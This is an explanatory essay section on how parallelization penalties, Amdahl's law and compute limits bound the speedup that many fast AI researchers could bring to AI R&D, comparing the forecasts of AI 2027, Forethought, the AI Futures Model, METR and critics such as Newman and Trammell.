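A heavier parallelization penalty may limit AI's speedup of research less than it seems to, because a company with AI researchers can choose to run fewer, faster copies. Human organisations can grow only by hiring more people, since they can't hire an engineer who thinks 30 times as fast. The worse the AI copies are at working together, the more the company gains by choosing speed over numbers.

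Suppose a company has 900 times its former labour. If λ is 0.7 and all of the labour comes as extra workers at human speed, research speeds up 117-fold. If it comes as 30 times the workers at 30 times human speed, research speeds up 324-fold, which is 2.8 times as much. Faster workers have a larger advantage when the penalty for parallel work is heavier. If λ is 0.4, the two speedups are 15-fold and 117-fold, so the second is nearly eight times the first.

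The total still falls, from 324 to 117. A heavier penalty makes speed more valuable relative to copies, but it doesn't make research faster. The reply does show that it is wrong to apply an exponent measured on human teams to the whole 900-fold increase in labour, as if the AIs were 900 times as many people. The exponent applies to the 30-fold increase in the number of agents and doesn't reduce the 30-fold gain in speed. Nor does it reduce the gain from an AI assistant that lets each existing researcher work twice as fast, because the assistant adds no workers.

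The reply is weaker when experiments take a fixed amount of time. A project might need three weeks of a person's thinking and coding and one week of training a test model. At 45 tokens a second, about four times human speed by Dean's estimate, the thinking and coding take five days and the whole project takes twelve. At 1,350 tokens a second, they take four hours, but the project still takes just over seven days, so a 30-fold increase in token speed makes the project only 1.7 times as fast. Trammell points out that more chips can't always shorten the training week, because some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but each run gets shorter only when chips get faster or some other technology improves.

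A company in this position can also use the chips for experiments instead of AI researchers. Dean expects OpenBrain to do this. He forecasts that the share of its computing power that goes to experiments will rise from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027. The share that runs AI researchers will rise only from 1% to 6%, because with a larger share OpenBrain would have plenty of labour but too little computing power for experiments.

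### The slow corporations

Because fast AI researchers don't exist yet, Ryan Greenblatt and Lifland test people's beliefs about the speedup by having them imagine slow human researchers instead. Their guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), written mainly by Greenblatt, describes three companies with the same total amount of computing.

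| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | today's median | today's mix | the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips × years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp is a future AI company with human staff. AutomatedCorp is the same company after it has replaced them with AIs that work 50 times as fast, so it fits 50 years of work into one calendar year. The factor of 50 already includes a factor of 3 for working round the clock. SlowCorp is the reverse case, with staff 50 times slower than NormalCorp's. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's output for a year in a tenth of that time or less. They argue that if slowing the staff down reduces progress by a factor of 10, speeding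 them up should increase it by at least about as much, and their best guess is a factor of 20. By the same argument, a reader who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp should expect little speedup from AutomatedCorp.

The comparison between SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp allows for the parallelization penalty by making the two steps unequal. SlowCorp has five times fewer people than NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times more. According to the post, this corresponds to an exponent of 0.7 for the first step and 0.3 for the second, so each changes speed about threefold. In the comments, a reply to worries about coordination uses 0.4, which apparently comes from studies of software projects. At 0.4, the 50-fold increase in workers gives about a fivefold gain in speed, for AIs that are already 50 times as fast.

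Their guess of 20 therefore implies that extra copies add little. With λ at 0.3, AutomatedCorp's labour is worth a speed gain of 50 × 3.2, or about 160. If better researchers account for a factor of 2.5, as in AI 2027, then speed and numbers together account for 8, and the overall exponent p is 0.12. Thirty times the workers would then bring 1.5 times the progress, or 1.8 times if better researchers added nothing. Both figures are well below the 3 in AI 2027's step-by-step estimate, though Greenblatt and Lifland chose 0.3 as a deliberately harsh assumption, not a measurement.

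The argument needs a reason to think that research responds about equally to more labour and to less. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than humans and no better at research than a median human researcher. Human researchers would look like AutomatedCorp to these aliens, and an alien sceptic could say that such fast workers would soon run out of useful things to do. Human experience suggests that the sceptic would be wrong. Greenblatt and Lifland conclude that people have no better grounds for making the same claim about AI unless they have specific evidence that returns run out at the human level.

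Companies already balance their spending on staff and chips, which might be evidence that adding labour alone would help research much less than removing it would hurt. Similarly, a farm with the right amount of water would lose most of its wheat with a hundredth of the water but gain little from a hundred times as much. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this balance matters much. The computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, when the image-recognition program AlexNet set off the deep learning boom, so research evidently works across a wide range of ratios of labour to compute.

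A commenter on the post objected that what matters is the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, which hasn't grown ten-million-fold because the largest models have grown too. The reply was that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size, giving up perhaps four years' worth of algorithmic progress. But some discoveries may need large models. The commenter doubted that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, would have led to today's reasoning models, since such small models are too weak to show whether the idea works. If that is right, more thinking can't fully replace large experiments, and the gain from moving up to AutomatedCorp is smaller than the loss from moving down to SlowCorp.

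Fixed experiment times also upset the symmetry, though Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore them. AutomatedCorp seems able to spend five of its 50 years on one training run with 50,000 chips, but in calendar time the run would have to finish in about five weeks on 2.5 million chips, and not every run can be split across that many. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher but only a week to use them, which is too short for an ordinary large training run. A reader who finds SlowCorp hopeless may be reacting to the time limit rather than the slow staff. To remove that effect, the reader has to imagine that SlowCorp's chips run each step 50 times as fast and that AutomatedCorp's take 50 times as long. SlowCorp then looks less hopeless, and AutomatedCorp's researchers spend much of their 50 years waiting for results.

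## Amdahl's law and the steps that copies cannot shorten

How much such waiting costs depends on its share of the work. If a share f of a job goes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law. For the lasagne with a second cook, f is 1/3 and s is 2, which gives the speedup of 1.2. As s grows, f/s shrinks towards nothing and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − f), which depends only on the part that stays slow.

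| Share of the work that speeds up | That share goes 30 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 96% | 14 | 20 | 25 |
| 99% | 23 | 50 | 100 |

AI 2027 estimates that the superhuman AI researcher would speed up research by a factor of 25. That would require 96% of the work to take no time, or 99.3% of it to go 30 times as fast.

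### From processors to researchers

Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued against computers that combine many processors. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were data-management "housekeeping", which seemed to have to run one step at a time. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share to 20%, but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds, to about 13%. The paper contains no equations, but its speedup limit of five to seven times roughly matches the caps these serial shares imply, which are 5 and 7.5 times.

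Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much. For AI copies doing research, that would mean extra copies add little unless each copy also gets faster. He also conceded that engineers had overcome one bottleneck after another, though it was always hard to foresee how.

Two decades later, Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) reported results from Sandia National Laboratories that seemed to violate the law. Three programs with a serial share of 0.4% to 0.8% ran 1,016 to 1,021 times as fast on 1,024 processors as on one, while Amdahl's formula gives only about 110 to 200 for those shares. The results differ because scientists with a bigger machine usually run a more detailed simulation in the same time, rather than the same simulation in less time, and nearly all of the added detail is parallel work. If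 a job runs on N processors and spends a share s′ of that time on serial steps, the speedup is N + (1 − N)s′. With 1,024 processors and a share of 0.4%, the speedup is about 1,020.

The two formulas are compatible. On a single processor, the serial steps would take up only about four millionths of the enlarged job's running time, and Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 1,020 for that share. Gustafson's version suits a company that wants to try many more independent ideas by the end of the month and has the chips to do it. AI 2027 is about reaching the next level of AI sooner, which is closer to Amdahl's fixed job.

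*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes a similar distinction for people who work with AI agents. More agents can do more routine work in the same time, but they don't shorten the unfamiliar part, because a person has to think it through. This conclusion holds only while people do that thinking, and AI 2027 predicts that they will no longer be doing it by August 2027.

### Three obstacles under one name

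People who cite Amdahl's law as a reason to doubt fast AI progress may mean any of three obstacles. More copies, faster copies and more capable AI affect each obstacle differently.

| What stays slow | More copies | Faster copies | AI that can do every research task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that only people can do | no help | no help | removes the obstacle |
| Thinking and coding steps that must follow one another | no help | shortens them | no help unless it is also faster |
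| Experiments of a fixed length | no help | no help | helps if it needs fewer or shorter ones |

Tasks that only people can do already have a visible effect in the software industry. The economist Demirer and coauthors find that AI's large effect on writing code shrinks at the later stages, where people review the changes and launch the product.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a general formula for this cap. If L people do research and AI can do a share α of the tasks, the most research capacity that unlimited computing power can buy is

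L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily plenty of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. If σ is 0, nothing makes up for anything else, and automating half the tasks at most doubles capacity, as in Amdahl's law. If σ is 0.5, it can quadruple capacity. More copies bring a company closer to the cap, but only new abilities raise it, and for any σ below 1 the cap disappears once α reaches 1.

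Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, list slow processes and hard-to-automate tasks as separate frictions on progress. The most important slow process they name is the training run, which can take three months or more. A company might avoid some of that wait by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues say that it is unclear how much either would help, and that there is no direct evidence of how much slow processes hold back progress. Smaller experiments can also be slow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers need a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model.

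### How coding 100 times as fast becomes a speedup of 5

Amdahl's law should matter most for the superhuman coder, because people still choose the experiments and interpret the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that the agents' speed, numbers and skill together make coding about 100 times as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR assumes that coding takes half of researchers' time, roughly the median of the figures that people he asks find reasonable. Research as a whole would then go 1.98 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed.

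Kokotajlo and Lifland still forecast a fivefold speedup. They argue that fast coding lets a company get more out of the same chips, and they guess a range for each way of doing so. They don't claim that fast coding saves enough time to explain the speedup.

| Effect of fast, plentiful coding | Factor |
|---|---|
| All the chips can go to the most important project for a while | 1.5 to 3 |
| Experiments can be smaller | 1.2 to 2 |
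| Bugs and forgotten runs waste less compute | 1.2 to 2 |
| Each experiment can test more | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Near-identical coders share blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |

The factors multiply to 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. With every factor at the bottom of its range, the product is 1.9, almost exactly what Amdahl's law gives. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5 and called it a guess. A similar list for the superhuman AI researcher had given 417, which they rejected, and they count that as a reason to go lower.

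The largest factor comes from moving chips between projects. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a team with a fifth of the company's chips would work only about 1.5 times as fast today if it had all of them, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. With a superhuman coder, having all the chips would make the team about five times as fast. The fivefold estimate leaves out the time people spend thinking. In a project that is 50% coding, 40% running experiments and 10% human thought, making coding instant would leave 50% of the original time. Five times the chips would then cut that to 18%, a speedup of about 2.8 times.

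Concentrating a company's chips on one project also makes the other teams wait. Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves say that the chips are hardly ever idle now, because one team's experiments run while another team codes. Concentrating them therefore changes the order of the experiments much more than their number. The company gains if the favoured project is worth more than the ones it displaces, or if later work can build on its results. A factor of 2 would be reasonable if the best project brought twice as much progress per chip as the average one, but the factor would be close to 1 if the projects were about equally good.

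The factor for waste is easier to check, because AI companies could measure it. A gain of 1.2 to 2 means that bugs, overlong runs and poor use of the chips now waste 17% to 50% of experiment compute. The top of that range would imply that the companies are very careless. The factors for smaller experiments and for more elaborate ones partly conflict, because an experiment that tests more variables usually needs more compute.

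All these gains also depend on the people who remain. Researchers who used to spend half their time coding now have twice as many hours for choosing and interpreting experiments. For research to go five times as fast, each of those hours has to produce 2.5 times as much progress as before. Bug-free, well-designed experiments would help, but running more small experiments might not, since someone has to choose and interpret each one.

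Kwa's analysis provides a check by a different method. His formula uses the same σ, here between coding and the rest of a researcher's work, and reduces to Amdahl's law when σ is 0. The last column below converts a researcher's productivity into a research speedup, holding compute fixed and using Greenblatt's rough exponent of 0.55, which Kwa quotes.

| How well coding makes up for other work | Researcher's productivity when coding is 100 times as fast | Research speedup |
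|---|---|---|
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 2.0 times | 1.5 |
| Partly (σ = 0.5) | 3.3 times | 1.9 |
| Well (σ = 1) | 10 times | 3.5 |

None of these reaches 5, which would require researchers to be about 19 times as productive. The forecast therefore looks high, although the exponent is a rough estimate.

The strict law looks too pessimistic as well. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding could never make up for other work, they would have had no use for more than twice the code. Kwa concludes that AI coding help alone makes Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. But AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and people may ask for programs they hardly need. Adjusting only for longer code lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1.

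Kokotajlo and Lifland have since changed their approach. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* treats coding and research taste separately, with further improvements in coding mattering less as experiment compute runs short.

### Newman's critique

Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, used the law to argue against the forecast as a whole in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (April 2025). His first premise is that AI research involves many different activities. Besides designing and running experiments, a company has to collect and clean data, write tests, manage training runs and check models for safety. Newman expects the list to grow, because fields such as law and business planning may each need their own training data and experts.

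He argues that AI will master some of these activities much later than others. The measurements behind the forecast come mainly from tidy programming tasks, which are also the easiest to train an AI on. Those measurements are weak evidence of how soon AI will be able to do the other activities.

Because the forecast speedups are so large, this unevenness would greatly reduce them. In Newman's experience, Amdahl's law often starts to matter when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast. AI 2027 forecasts a speedup of 5 times, then 25, 250, and finally 2,000. At 2,000 times, leaving 0.05% of the work at human speed would halve the speedup.

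The argument also assumes that a company can't easily substitute other work for the activities that stay slow. For example, if AI can't judge the quality of creative writing, a company may have no quick way to make its models write better, however fast everything else goes.

In the comments, Newman gave an example in which AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but is little or no help with the remaining ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can be at most 100 times as fast. Newman called the example oversimplified, since choosing experiments very well could make up for some of the slow work.

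This cap is a bigger problem for the later milestones than for the superhuman AI researcher. If 1% of the work stayed at human speed, research would still reach a speedup of 25 if the other 99% went 33 times as fast, but it could not reach 250 however fast the other 99% went.

Newman gave the example in reply to a commenter who thought Amdahl's law might favour AI. The commenter suggested that human research may be slow because people are especially bad at one crucial task, and that an AI that was good at it would remove the bottleneck. The commenter imagined 199 tasks that take people a year and one that takes them a century. An AI that was half as good as people at some of the 199 but 100 times better at the last could finish in two years. Newman replied that human AI research doesn't depend that heavily on any single serial task, and the commenter didn't name one.

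### Better experiments, and no slow tasks

Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a simpler version of the objection in their forecast. They imagined an AI far better than people at choosing experiments but worse at carrying them out. Even if carrying them out takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up, much better choices could more than double the pace of progress.

Amdahl's law does limit how soon a fixed set of tasks can be finished, but choosing experiments better reduces the number of tasks. A company that needs only a quarter as many experiments to make a discovery spends a quarter as much time running them, even though each experiment takes as long as before.

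Newman objected that overall progress is not simply the product of progress in each activity. Cleaning data or testing a model for safety may take as long as before, even if experiments are chosen better. He also expected AI to become good at carrying out experiments before it became good at choosing them. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the same order, with a superhuman coder that carries out experiments superbly while people still choose them. The AI in their example has the opposite strengths, so their reply supports the estimate of 25 for the superhuman AI researcher much better than the estimate of 5 for the superhuman coder.

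In the comments, Lifland granted that Newman's objection was more sophisticated than the one he had addressed. He and Kokotajlo regard research taste as a multiplier that doesn't depend on many separate abilities, and he asked Newman for examples of such abilities. He also expected AI's abilities to be less uneven. He reasoned that a coding project that takes a person months has vague goals and few checkable intermediate results, so training an AI to do it is about as hard as training it for fuzzier work. Full automation of coding would then not come long before that of everything else.

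Greenblatt objected that a superhuman AI researcher, by definition, does the whole job of the best human researchers. Even its weakest relevant ability must therefore be good enough, so no activities remain in which AI gives no help. If the AI were only slightly better than people at Newman's ten activities, and extra copies were useless for them, it would still do them 30 times as fast, which would raise the cap from 100 to 3,000.

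He also asked Newman to consider pure mathematics, assuming for simplicity that it needs no computing power for experiments. In his example, there are digital versions of the thousand best mathematicians, with a billion copies of each, all running at 1,000 times normal speed. Greenblatt expected mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times as fast. Mathematics also involves many kinds of work, and Newman's arguments apply to it about as well as to AI research. If they fail there, any limit on AI research must come from something mathematics doesn't depend on, and Greenblatt thought the obvious candidate was compute.

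This argument about speed is hard to fault, but it provides very little evidence about the effect of copies. Running the mathematicians at 1,000 times normal speed accounts for a factor of 1,000 by itself, so Greenblatt's prediction would still come true even if the billion copies of each one added almost nothing.

Newman answered that speed and numbers don't help when quality is what counts, so many fast agents that choose experiments badly may contribute little. Greenblatt replied that such agents would not qualify as superhuman AI researchers, so Newman must be objecting to how soon superhuman AI researchers arrive or to the speedup from the superhuman coder. Newman agreed that this described his view fairly well.

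Newman agreed that his use of Amdahl's law had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. He had taken "AI researcher" to cover what someone with that job title does, while Greenblatt thought that such an AI would probably have to rival the best human experts at basically everything except vision. In a follow-up post, Newman withdrew his expectation that the law would limit progress after each milestone, and suggested instead that companies might take longer to build AI that general. He still found the highest speedups hard to believe, and wanted a complete account of the work that goes into a new model, which he hadn't been able to find. Greenblatt also thought that AI 2027's speedups were too high, but that its estimates of how long people would need without AI were somewhat too long.

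Newman's later *When Decades Become Days* still raises the objection for the period before full automation, where it is strongest. Automating 80% of an engineer's work would not make research five times as fast, because progress also depends on chips and data. For the far end of the forecast, Newman sketches how research might become 2,500 times as fast: researchers choose experiments ten times better, learn five times as much from each one, lose none to bugs (which now ruin half), and use a twenty-fifth of the compute per experiment. All four changes improve the experiments, which is what Kokotajlo and Lifland's reply relies on.

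### What full automation leaves

Full automation removes the tasks that only people can do, almost by definition, though a few may remain. One commenter on Newman's post pointed out that people have to replace failed chips and cables during large training runs. Lifland said he would treat data collection separately from the speedup, so a shortage of human data could slow a company down without changing the figure of 25.

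Steps that must follow one another also remain, but like the lasagne's layers, they go faster when the agents do.

Fixed-length experiments are the obstacle that remains after full automation, because neither adding copies nor running them faster can shorten these experiments. Some of them take place outside the laboratory. Newman describes how Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, rented a car park beside some apartment buildings in San Francisco, where its idle cars began honking at one another in the middle of the night. Waymo's engineers discovered the problem only by using many cars in a real city. An AI company can avoid some of these delays by relying on quick tests, which another commenter compares to people inventing aeroplanes without waiting for evolution. Whether quick tests can teach the company enough depends on the experiments rather than the number of agents.

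AI 2027 estimates that thinking 30 times as fast would make research 7 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, those figures imply that 11% of research time is waiting that faster thinking can't shorten. This calculation attributes the whole loss to waiting, although the polls behind the 7 asked about scarce compute. Once everyone works 30 times as fast, waiting takes up 79% of the remaining time. Having 30 times as many agents could at best eliminate the other 21%, which would make research a further 1.26 times as fast and put the overall exponent p at no more than 0.07. AI 2027 gives those agents a factor of 3, so most of that gain has to come from better experiments.

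## Growth models with a penalty for parallel work

Amdahl's law treats the slow steps of a job as fixed. In practice, a company with plenty of one input can often get by with less of another. For example, researchers with time to spare can design experiments that need fewer chips. Economists who study long-run growth model this substitution by multiplying the inputs together, each raised to a power. Several forecasters have applied such equations to AI research, with the parallelization penalty as one of the powers.

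### What goes into the equation

One of the simplest versions is in Forethought's paper on the software intelligence explosion, which Davidson and Houlden wrote. (A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves its own software so quickly that progress accelerates without any more chips.) If N is the number of workers and v is their speed, software improves at a yearly growth rate of

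g = k × (v × N^λ)^α × C^(1 − α) × S^(−β)

where k is a constant that makes the equation match today's pace. The other symbols are:

- S, the level of the software. It doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when the AI improves in some other way that is worth as much.
- λ, the labour exponent, which converts extra workers into an equivalent gain in speed. The speed v has no such exponent, because a faster worker needs no extra coordination.
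- C, the experiment compute.
- α, the labour share, which measures how strongly the pace depends on labour rather than compute. If α is 0.5, workers have to become four times as fast to double the pace.
- β, which measures how much harder it becomes to find improvements. With the same staff and chips, doubling S divides the growth rate by 2^β.

With C and S constant, the overall exponent p is the product αλ, and Forethought uses the same letter for it.

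### How well labour can replace compute

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which earlier described how well coding makes up for other work, also applies to labour and compute. METR illustrates it with left and right shoes, which can't replace each other, and butter and margarine, which can. Formally, σ measures how much a company changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. If chips become 10% more expensive relative to researchers, and the company responds by using about 10% fewer chips per researcher, σ is about 1. If it barely changes the mix, σ is close to 0.

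Forethought's equation sets σ to 1, which gives the Cobb–Douglas form. Doubling labour then always raises the pace by the same proportion, however scarce compute becomes. When σ is below 1, compute limits the gain from extra labour.

The table applies different values of σ to AI 2027's workforce, with λ at 0.6 and α at 0.5. When σ isn't 1, the pace is (αL^ρ + 1 − α)^(1/ρ), where L is the increase in labour after the parallelization penalty and ρ is 1 − 1/σ.

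| σ | Workers 30 times as fast | Also 30 times as many | Gain from the extra copies | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.03 | 2 |
| 0.87 | 4.4 | 8.9 | 2.0 | about 100 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 15 | 2.8 | none |
| 2 | 10 | 66 | 6.3 | none |

The value of extra copies therefore depends on σ as well as λ. When σ is 0.5, even perfectly coordinated agents (λ = 1) would add only 3% to what speed had already achieved.

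The AI Futures Model uses a σ of about 0.87, slightly below 1, because its developers thought it implausible that unlimited compute could produce unlimited progress with a constant staff, as Cobb–Douglas implies. METR's simpler timelines model uses Cobb–Douglas. Kwa defends this choice on the grounds that unlimited compute might really bring enormous progress, starting with a speedup of 100 to 1,000 times. He adds that the choice makes little difference because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period he models.

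The second reason is weaker for AI 2027's workforce. Its labour grows 900-fold, or about 230-fold after the penalty, while compute stays fixed. Lowering σ from 1 to 0.87 reduces the pace by only 9% when labour grows tenfold, but by 42% when it grows 230-fold.

Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute as mixed. Experiments that use little compute may reveal little about what works in the largest models. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and further research might improve those extrapolations, which would make labour a better substitute for compute than it is now.

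### Davidson and Houlden's calculation

Forethought applies its equation to the same workforce as AI 2027. Its median assumptions are α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6.

- The extra copies multiply the pace by 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8.
- The extra speed multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5.
- Together they multiply it by 15.

The paper gives the first exponent as α^λ, but it should be αλ. Using α^λ would give a value of 9.4 for the copies, so the 2.8 must come from using the product αλ.

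The total is 30^(α(1 + λ)), so it depends more on the labour share, α, than on the parallelization penalty, λ. Changing λ to 0.4 or 0.8 gives a total of 11 or 21. Changing α by the same amount, to 0.3 or 0.7, gives 5 or 45, because α affects both speed and copies, while λ affects only copies.

The position of λ in the equation also matters. In the version Forethought uses for its simulation, λ applies to labour and compute together, and speed has no separate term. Entering a 900-fold increase in labour therefore counts faster thinking as more workers and gives only 900^0.3, or 7.7. Forethought avoids this mistake by calculating the initial speedup separately.

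Forethought lowers its estimate from 15 to 8 because the easiest improvements would already be gone, which concerns β rather than λ. Forethought also compares the new pace with that of 2020 to 2024, whereas AI 2027 compares AI with humans working on the same problems at the same time. If ideas become harder to find in the meantime, Forethought's figure falls, but AI 2027's doesn't necessarily. The 8 is therefore not directly comparable with AI 2027's 25, and it isn't evidence that extra copies are worth less than 2.8.

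After the initial jump, the result depends mainly on a ratio that Forethought calls the returns to software research:

r = αλ / β

The parameter r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software means more AI labour, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Forethought's median estimate of r is 1.2, so with p at 0.3, β is 0.25. Each doubling of software then takes about 3% less time than the one before, until the software approaches its limits.

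Historical data can yield an estimate of r without determining λ. A field where parallel work is easy but ideas quickly become scarce can have the same r as one where parallel work is hard and ideas remain plentiful. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* likewise notes that data on AI progress determine λ only jointly with other parameters. Forethought can therefore treat the parallelization penalty as a less important input to its simulation, but the penalty still matters for the initial jump, which requires a separate value of p.

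### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model applies λ only to coding. It calculates research progress in five steps.

1. It adds human and AI labour on each coding task, then combines the tasks. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another (σ is about 0.33), so the ones that AI does badly hold back the rest.
2. It raises the total to the power λ = 0.5.
3. It combines the result with experiment compute, using the σ of 0.87. Compute has its own penalty, an exponent of 0.65, so doubling the chips counts as 1.6 times the compute.
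4. It multiplies by research taste, averaged over everyone who chooses experiments.
5. It adjusts for the growing difficulty of finding improvements, as Forethought's equation does.

The research speedup from having 30 times as many coders depends on how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour and current chips. The developers are very unsure of that speed, with a 90% interval of 2 to 201 times the normal pace.

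The geometric midpoint of that range is a limit of 20 times. At that limit, having 30 times as many coders would speed up research by a factor of about 1.8, for an overall exponent p of 0.17. Limits of 2 and 201 would give speedups of about 1.2 and 2.4. If the coders were already 30 times as fast, having 30 times as many would speed up research by only another factor of 1.5, because the faster coders would already have used up much of the speedup the chips allow. In Forethought's equation, the extra coders multiply research speed by 2.8 whether or not the coders are already faster.

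AI 2027 assigned a factor of 3 to its extra agents, which do a researcher's whole job rather than only the coding. In the newer model, this broader role doesn't justify the higher figure, because research taste is an average and adding researchers of the same quality doesn't improve the choice of experiments. Thirty times as many researchers would help only through their coding. The newer model, which is by AI 2027's forecasters, thus implies that copies contribute roughly half as much as they guessed in April 2025.

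Taking an average probably penalizes large groups too heavily, because a large group can examine more proposals and catch more bad ones, a benefit of extra agents that Kokotajlo and Lifland list. The model also applies the same λ to people and AIs, though its developers agree that different penalties would be better.

With λ at 0.5, it matters whether a figure for AI's help with coding refers to speed or to the number of engineers. The model's median for the start of 2026 was that AI help was like having 1.8 times as many software engineers, which increases speed by 34% (√1.8 ≈ 1.34).

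In its summer 2026 update, the AI Futures Project describes coding uplift as a speedup factor and gives the full model's median as 32 when coding is completely automated. If 32 is a multiple of coders' speed, it is equivalent to having about 1,000 times as many coders, but if it is a multiple of their number, as the earlier 1.8 was, it is equivalent to making them 5.7 times as fast.

The update lists no change to λ. Its main change to the forecast of progress after automation is to account for the time it takes to train a new model before a company can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast progress less likely. One of the three forecasters also worries about unforeseen serial bottlenecks. He therefore gives a 25% chance that the period from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything lasts at least six months, however short it is in the forecasting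 model.

METR's simpler model doesn't separate λ from the labour share. Kwa puts the combined exponent for labour and compute between 0.8 and 1, and assumes that labour accounts for 12% to 35% of it. The overall exponent p is then between 0.10 and 0.35, so 30 times the workers would bring 1.4 to 3.3 times the progress.

### Why similar values of λ are weak evidence

The three models with a separate λ use similar values for it, including 0.56, which follows from AI 2027's factors of 7 for speed and 3 for copies.

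| Model | λ | Overall exponent p | Progress from 30 times the workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 3 times |
| Forethought | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.8 times |
| AI Futures Model, with a limit of 20 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 1.8 times |
| METR's simpler model | not separate | 0.10 to 0.35 | 1.4 to 3.3 times |

The closeness of these λ values (0.5, 0.56 and 0.6) isn't strong evidence, because they are assumptions rather than measurements, or in AI 2027's case follow from guesses. The forecasters also aren't independent. Kokotajlo and Lifland worked on both AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model, and AI 2027 and Forethought drew on each other's surveys. Kwa based his parameters on "educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around".

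The same people also comment on each other's work. Davidson is a co-author of Chan and colleagues' paper, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges feedback from Davidson, Trammell and Chan. These exchanges help catch mistakes, but they also make it more likely that everyone will settle on the same plausible number.

AI 2027's value of 0.56 is also much less precise than it looks. Its 90% interval for the extra agents, from 1.5 to 6, corresponds to a λ between 0.21 and 0.92, even if the factor of 7 for speed is exactly right. Nearly any value the other forecasters might have picked would have fallen within that range.

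Models that agree on λ can still differ on the pace of progress. By Forethought's rough calculation, its model gives only about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than AI 2027's median scenario.

### Trammell's ceiling

Trammell, the head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, objects to keeping the exponent constant, because it implies that a large enough workforce could reach any speed, however heavy the penalty. If p is 0.3, a thousand times as many workers make research 8 times as fast, and about 5 quadrillion times as many would complete a year's research in ten minutes.

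Trammell considers this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity within ten minutes. They have to find a possible improvement, install it and test it, and they will probably need several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but without one, extra engineers can't shorten the sequence.

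Trammell therefore adds a ceiling to the model. The effective amount of research is either the amount of labour and other inputs available or the amount that current methods can use in parallel, whichever is smaller. He calls these methods *parallelization technology*. They include anything that helps divide work, coordinate it and combine the results, such as the factory simulator or Anthropic's system for running teams of AI agents.

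He doesn't estimate the ceiling, but a numerical example shows its effect. Suppose p is 0.3 and current methods can use either 10 or 100 times the present workforce.

| Increase in workers | Progress with no ceiling | Ceiling at 10 times the workforce | Ceiling at 100 times the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 30 times | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 times | 7.9 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
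| 1 million times | 63 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The objection matters for AI 2027's 30-fold increase only if the ceiling is below 30 times the present workforce, but it matters more for larger workforces. Chan and colleagues estimate that a leading company's present compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers, so the increase would be about a thousandfold. In the example, even the higher ceiling would halve the speedup from that increase.

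The AI Futures Model already limits what unlimited labour can achieve, because its σ is below 1. That limit comes from the shortage of compute, so more chips would raise it. Trammell's limit comes instead from the difficulty of working in parallel, and more chips for running agents or experiments don't by themselves remove it.

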